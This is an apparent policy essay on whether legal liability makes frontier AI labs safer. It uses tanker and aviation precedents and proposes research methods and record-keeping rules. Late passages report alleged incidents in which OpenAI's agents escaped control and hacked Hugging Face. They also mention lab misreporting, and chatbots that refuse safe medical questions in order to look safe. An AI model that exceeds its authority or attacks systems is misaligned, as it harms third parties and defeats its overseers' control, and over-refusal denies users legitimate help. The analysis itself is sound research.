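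In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to study accidents. Once an aircraft passed the limit, its chance of an accident fell by about 14 percent. Owners and pilots could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay, and they seem to have become more careful. They filed more flight plans, wore seat belts more often and flew less at night. They also retired older aircraft, so part of the decline came from less flying.

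This is weak evidence on whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer aircraft, because an aircraft that turned 18 in 1995 was built in 1977, and no lawsuit could change its original design.

Rubin and Shepherd found a similar pattern in a much wider set of accidents. They estimate that state laws limiting liability between 1981 and 2000 were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents, although one of the reforms was associated with more deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people took more care when they expected less compensation. But the study uses death rates for whole states, so it can't show whether the people who avoided accidents had changed their behaviour.

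Less liability can make potential victims more careful only if they can do something about the risk. A company that lets an AI agent make payments can cap the agent's spending. But a suicidal teenager is in no position to take precautions against a chatbot, and a patient whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack may have had no warning.

### Oil tankers after 1990

In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which increased tanker owners' liability and also required double hulls, so either change could explain a later fall in spills.

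The act made owners strictly liable for cleanup costs and damages, up to $1,200 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's size. The limit under the earlier federal law was $150. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the maximum rose from $15 million to $120 million. The limit does not apply if the owner's gross negligence or violation of a federal safety rule contributed to the spill, and states can impose unlimited liability. Before their ships use US ports, owners must also prove that they can pay.

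Timing helps to separate the effects of the two changes. The new liability rules applied almost immediately, while Congress gave owners from 1995 to 2015 to phase out single-hulled tankers. Spills in US waters fell sharply in the early 1990s, when few tankers had double hulls. In its 1998 assessment of the law, the National Research Council attributed the drop partly to owners' greater awareness of what a spill would cost them and to better inspections by port authorities and the companies that hired the ships.

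Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) studied accidents in US waters and estimated that a double hull reduced the average amount spilled by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges. Liability seems to have changed how owners ran their ships before the building rule made double hulls common.

The case for liability rests mostly on this timing, which could have other explanations. Large spills worldwide had already fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about nine a year in the 1980s, according to the industry body ITOPF. The *Exxon Valdez* disaster would have frightened shipowners even without a new law. Some of the risk may also have moved to other companies. Royal Dutch/Shell announced in 1990 that it would stop sending its own tankers to most US ports, which left more of the trade to shipowners that might have had less to lose.

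### When liability changed conduct

Liability seems to work best when victims can be identified and can prove what caused their loss, the defendant knows of a useful precaution and has enough money to pay, and claims arrive promptly. No study has tested these five conditions together, and the industries differ in many other ways.

Most injured patients never sue, whereas the owners of an oil-covered beach know they have a claim and whom to sue. It was harder for GM's victims to tell, because the crashes could look like driver error until someone examined the switch. Public records can help. Galasso and Luo found that the likelihood of lawsuits over medical devices depended significantly on whether the FDA published injury reports or kept them in a nonpublic database.

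A company that can't take precautions to reduce a risk may leave the business, as the polymer suppliers did. And if the company best placed to prevent harm can't pay for it, victims may sue a richer company that had much less control over the product, as they did after Vitek went bankrupt.

The table applies the conditions to a frontier lab.

| Condition | Harm to individual users | Large-scale harm |
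|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Mostly met, since families can often find the conversations | Partly met, since victims may not know that an AI model was involved |
| Provable causation | Partly met, since logs show what the model wrote but a suicide can have several causes | Met if logs trace the harm to the lab's own agent, but rarely if a criminal used downloaded weights |
| Known precautions | Mostly met for self-harm, through monitoring, age checks and parental controls | Partly met, since containment and security help but misuse and unpredictable behaviour have no complete fix |
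| Solvent defendant | Met by the leading labs | Met for losses in the tens of billions of dollars, but not for a disaster on the scale of Covid |
| Prompt claims | Partly met, since Adam Raine's family sued within months but had no verdict more than a year later | Not met for a first catastrophe, since nobody can claim damages until it happens |

Even when victims file claims promptly, payment can take years. A jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court cut the award to about $508 million in 2008, 19 years after the Exxon Valdez spill. But Exxon had to spend more than $2 billion on the cleanup within a few years, so other shipowners could see what a spill would cost long before the litigation ended.

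Tanker owners also had to prove they could pay before they entered a US port, which made them deal with the risk before an accident. A similar rule for frontier labs would partly make up for the lack of earlier claims over catastrophes, but it would help less where effective precautions don't yet exist. Tanker owners already knew how to train crews and maintain ships when their liability rose, while a lab may have no reliable way to stop a capable agent from exceeding its authority. In that case, the choice closest to Shell's would be to keep the agent off the market.

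## What evidence would show liability changing a lab's decisions?

Researchers could study liability in hospitals and oil shipping because they could count injuries and spills before and after a law changed. Frontier labs publish few comparable figures, so a researcher would have to check each link between the harm and a lab's decision to find out whether liability changed it.

| Link | What to expect if liability matters | Where to look | What would count against it |
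|---|---|---|---|
| Someone foresees a harm | Staff describe the harm before the lab acts | Test reports, incident logs | The lab acted before anyone there knew of the harm |
| A claim could succeed | Lawyers rate the claim as stronger after an unfavourable ruling | Legal memos, court rulings, settlement offers | The lab's lawyers expected to win easily |
| The claim is costly | Loss reserves, premiums or legal bills rise, or customers leave | Accounts, insurers' quotes and conditions, bankruptcy filings | An insurer pays everything and charges the lab no more |
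| The cost reaches decision-makers | The people approving a launch see an estimate of the legal risk | Launch-review and board minutes, budgets, bonus rules | The legal department pays, and the launch team never hears about it |
| They change a decision | The lab spends more time, staff or computing power on the dangers it could be sued over | System cards (labs' published reports on their models), release dates, staffing and computing records | Equally serious dangers with no legal risk get the same increase |

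Public records are most useful for the third link. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, is in Chapter 11, a US procedure for reorganising or selling a company under court protection. In December 2026 it was seeking approval for two sales totalling $44.7 million (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). A company in Chapter 11 must list its debts, its lawsuits and many of its recent payments, so the filings may reveal something about what its secret settlements cost. If lawsuits account for only a small part of its debts, they probably weren't the main reason it failed.

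Minutes and private notes matter most for the fourth link, but outsiders rarely see them unless somebody sues. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins led to the release of thousands of pages of evidence and testimony, including notes in which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman asked what would get him to a billion dollars (The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*). OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had cherry-picked the documents. A single launch memo could be cherry-picked too, so a researcher would want the minutes of every launch, including those where nobody mentioned a lawsuit.

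Staff numbers are easier to get but harder to interpret. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi, but that total doesn't show how many looked for dangers in its models. A lab could also increase its reported safety headcount by renaming a team. Records of how much computing power went to safety tests would be harder to manipulate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to these records, along with governance records and staff interviews.

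### Why timing is not enough

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager, for violent content. It did not tell the police because it judged that the conversations did not show an imminent and credible risk. She opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The province and victims' families are suing OpenAI in California.

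That same month, OpenAI promised to improve how it refers threats to the police and catches banned users who return, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Fear of a lawsuit could explain the promise, but so could the deaths, the press coverage or pressure from Canadian officials, whom OpenAI briefed on the changes. New laws, which often follow the same events, are another possible cause.

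The court record may help separate these explanations. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs in the case secret, allowing it to hide little more than instructions for making weapons (Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026)). The logs can show what OpenAI could have known about the danger. A researcher would need the internal messages from February to learn why OpenAI changed its police referrals.

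### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for testing explanations of a single event by looking for evidence that each one predicts. It suits frontier labs because there are few of them to compare. Collier (2011) stresses in *Understanding Process Tracing* that the work starts with careful description. To explain a delay, for example, a researcher must know the original launch date, which labs often keep private.

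Collier sorts evidence by how much it proves. The strongest practical evidence about a lab would be a memo that delays a release by four weeks and gives expected damages as the reason. Researchers call this a smoking gun, because a lab would rarely write such a memo for any other reason. Judge Alsup's finding that Anthropic became less keen on pirated books for legal reasons comes close, but it concerns training data, not safety.

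Even a memo citing lawsuits as a reason to delay a release wouldn't quite prove that liability changed the decision. A safety team that wanted more time might mention lawsuits because it thought executives would listen to a lawyer. The evidence would be stronger if the launch committee had approved the release, received an estimate of damages and then reversed its decision without any new test results.

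Other evidence provides what Collier calls a hoop test, where failing rules out an explanation but passing does little to confirm it. If liability worked by persuading the committee, someone on the committee must have known about the legal risk. Proof that nobody knew would rule out that explanation, but proof that someone did would add little, since executives usually know their company could be sued. Even if nobody on the committee knew, liability could have worked in another way, such as through a condition in the lab's insurance policy.

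Newer versions of the method assign probabilities to the evidence. In an invented example, a researcher starts by thinking there is a 30 percent chance that liability caused a delay.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if liability was the cause | Chance if it was not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo citing expected damages | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
| Proof that the committee knew of the risk | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
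| A lawsuit in the month before the delay | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |

Failing to find a memo lowers the researcher's belief only to 21 percent, because the memo could be legally privileged or the lab could make its decisions in meetings. The lawsuit's timing barely changes the belief, since labs are sued often and delay releases for many reasons.

Liability may be only one of several causes of a decision, a possibility the table leaves out. In a 2019 addendum, Collier points to work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations can both be true. Fear of damages and fear of bad publicity might each have been too weak alone to delay a launch but strong enough together. The researcher should therefore ask whether the lab would have launched on time if nobody could have sued it.

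### Measuring the reaction to a ruling

An event study measures how much a company's share price moves on the day of some news, after subtracting the movement expected from the rest of the market. For instance, if a court ruled that software is a product, a fall in Anthropic's shares would suggest that investors expected the ruling to cost it money.

Only a very costly ruling would clearly affect a lab's share price. If Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion and its shares typically moved 2.5 percent a day for unrelated reasons, a researcher would usually look for a move at least twice that size, or $75 billion. Averaging the effects of 25 similar rulings would lower that threshold to about $15 billion, but courts may take years to issue that many. Investors may also have expected the ruling, in which case the price would have moved earlier.

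A fall in the share price also doesn't show whether the lab became more careful. Outside testers could test this by giving each lab's chatbot the same secret set of conversations every week and looking for a jump in safe answers after a ruling. This would work best for quick changes, such as a new filter. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for teenagers five months after Judge Conway's ruling, and by then too much else had happened to attribute the ban to the ruling.

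### Comparing products or states

A law that increases liability for some products and not others allows a better comparison. If a state made labs strictly liable for harm their chatbots cause to children, researchers could compare the versions for teenagers and adults before and after the law took effect. If dangerous answers fell from 20 to 8 per 10,000 test conversations in the teenagers' version and from 20 to 15 in the adults' version, general progress would explain five of the 12 fewer dangerous answers in the teenagers' version, and the law might have caused the other seven.

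This comparison assumes that the two versions would have improved at the same rate without the law, which researchers can partly check by looking at trends from before it took effect. It also assumes that the law didn't affect the adults' version. If the lab retrained the model behind both, adults would get safer answers too, and the study would underestimate the law's effect.

Comparing states runs into the same problem. Bernard and Hendrix report that courts in nine states are due to hear similar claims against OpenAI from state attorneys general. The courts may reach different results, but OpenAI is unlikely to train a separate model for one state. It could more easily vary its age checks or parental controls by state, so researchers should look for differences there first.

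The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death concerns ChatGPT's advice about her medication. If her parents won, researchers could check whether OpenAI tightened its rules on medication advice but not its rules on other advice it had not been sued over. A single change of this kind would suggest that liability affected OpenAI's decisions but would not prove it, because losing the case would also bring publicity about medication.

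### Comparing insured and uninsured developers

Another study could test whether insurance makes AI companies more careful. Researchers would run the same attacks on the AI agents of insured and uninsured companies, then record how often the attacks succeeded and how quickly each company fixed the weaknesses.

Simply comparing insured and uninsured companies would mislead, because insurers may accept only careful companies, or companies that expect trouble may be the most eager to buy cover. Testing every applicant before the insurer decides, and again a year later, would reduce the problem. The fairest comparison would be between companies that barely passed the insurer's assessment and those that barely failed it, although a company that failed might improve its security in order to reapply, which would distort even this comparison.

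An insurer could better measure the effect of its inspections by choosing at random which customers to inspect first. AIUC's quarterly tests of its customers' agents may already supply part of the data. But most companies in such a study would be small firms that build on a lab's model, so the results might not apply well to a lab whose insurance covers a tiny share of what it could lose.

### When there are only five labs

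If a law covered two of five labs, those two might improve the most by luck. Five labs make ten possible pairs, so the chance of this is one in ten if the law had no effect. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in 20, which a study that only ranked these labs by improvement could not achieve.

More lawsuits don't solve the problem of isolating liability's effect on a lab's decisions. Plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026, but researchers can study only one lab's response to them. OpenAI also differs from its competitors in many ways besides being sued more often. Labs also affect one another, since they read the same rulings, hire one another's staff and copy successful safeguards. A lab that nobody has sued may become more careful because a rival was sued, which makes the two labs look alike and hides the effect of liability.

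*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) points out that evidence from within a single case helps guard against the mistakes of only comparing cases. A few well-documented launch decisions at frontier labs would probably be better evidence than a statistical study of all five companies.

### Fewer injuries or fewer successful claims?

A lab can cut its legal costs without making anyone safer. For example, a contract term that caps damages or sends disputes to private arbitration may only reduce how many victims recover money, or how much they get, whereas a better safeguard reduces the number of injuries.

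Anthropic warns investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" when its agents cause harm (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*). That risk gives it some reason to make the agents safer as well as to limit its liability by contract. Warnings to users are harder to classify as either precautions or legal protection, because users may act on them. If a lab adds a warning about medical advice and lawsuits fall by half, the warning counts as a real precaution only if fewer people get hurt.

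Counting injuries is difficult even for a very large service. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If one in 100 million of them were seriously harmed by a bad answer each week, there would be about 156 such injuries a year, yet a random sample of a million users in a given week would probably contain none. Researchers would have to measure dangerous answers instead, and use medical or court records to check whether those answers lead to injuries.

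Researchers should also count how often the model refuses safe questions, since a chatbot that refuses every question about medicines would score perfectly on safety. A lab's injury rate can also fall because it sent vulnerable users elsewhere. The teenagers who left Character.AI may be safer now, or they may be using an app with fewer protections.

### Signs of suppressed testing

A fall in the number of dangers a lab reports could mean that its models are safer or that it has stopped looking for problems. Comparing the lab's records with an outside auditor's findings can help show which. Suppose an auditor finds 30 flaws in a model, and the lab had already recorded 15 of them. If a year later the lab has recorded only three of the 30 flaws the auditor finds in the next model, its staff are probably searching less thoroughly or writing less down. Confidential interviews could show which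 of the two is happening. The auditor's tests would need to be similarly difficult each year.

Another sign is a gap between what a lab tells the public and what it tells investigators. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The allegations are unproven, and the cases were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI may have had good reasons to leave out minor incidents, so a fair comparison needs a fixed definition of what to report.

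The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that its investigation had been extensive and transparent, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found.

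Another useful sign is whether the lab or an outsider notices an incident first. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If outsiders discover a growing share of a lab's incidents, its monitoring is falling behind, whether or not fear of lawsuits is the reason.

Missing records are more ambiguous, because a company may have deleted them to save money or protect privacy rather than to hide evidence. The New York Times and other publishers have asked a federal judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding tools that could search its training data for their articles (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A deletion is more suspicious if it departs from the company's usual schedule soon after a lawsuit becomes likely.

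### Records worth requiring

Requiring labs to keep more records could encourage them to put less in writing. One remedy is to make them register each safety test before running it, as medical researchers register clinical trials, so that an abandoned test leaves a visible gap. The most useful requirements would be these:

- Legislatures could require labs to register planned safety tests, report whether they finished them and explain any they dropped.
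- Legislatures could also require a signed record of every decision to release, delay or shelve a major model, with the original date and the reasons. Legal advice could stay in a separate file.
- Regulators could collect incident reports under a common definition and publish yearly totals, including how many incidents outsiders found first.
- Labs could have to report each year how many staff and how much computing power they devote to safety, with an auditor checking the figures.
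- Insurers could report, without naming customers, which safeguards they required, whom they refused and what claims they paid.
- Courts could make public any product changes promised in a settlement, even if the amount paid stays secret.
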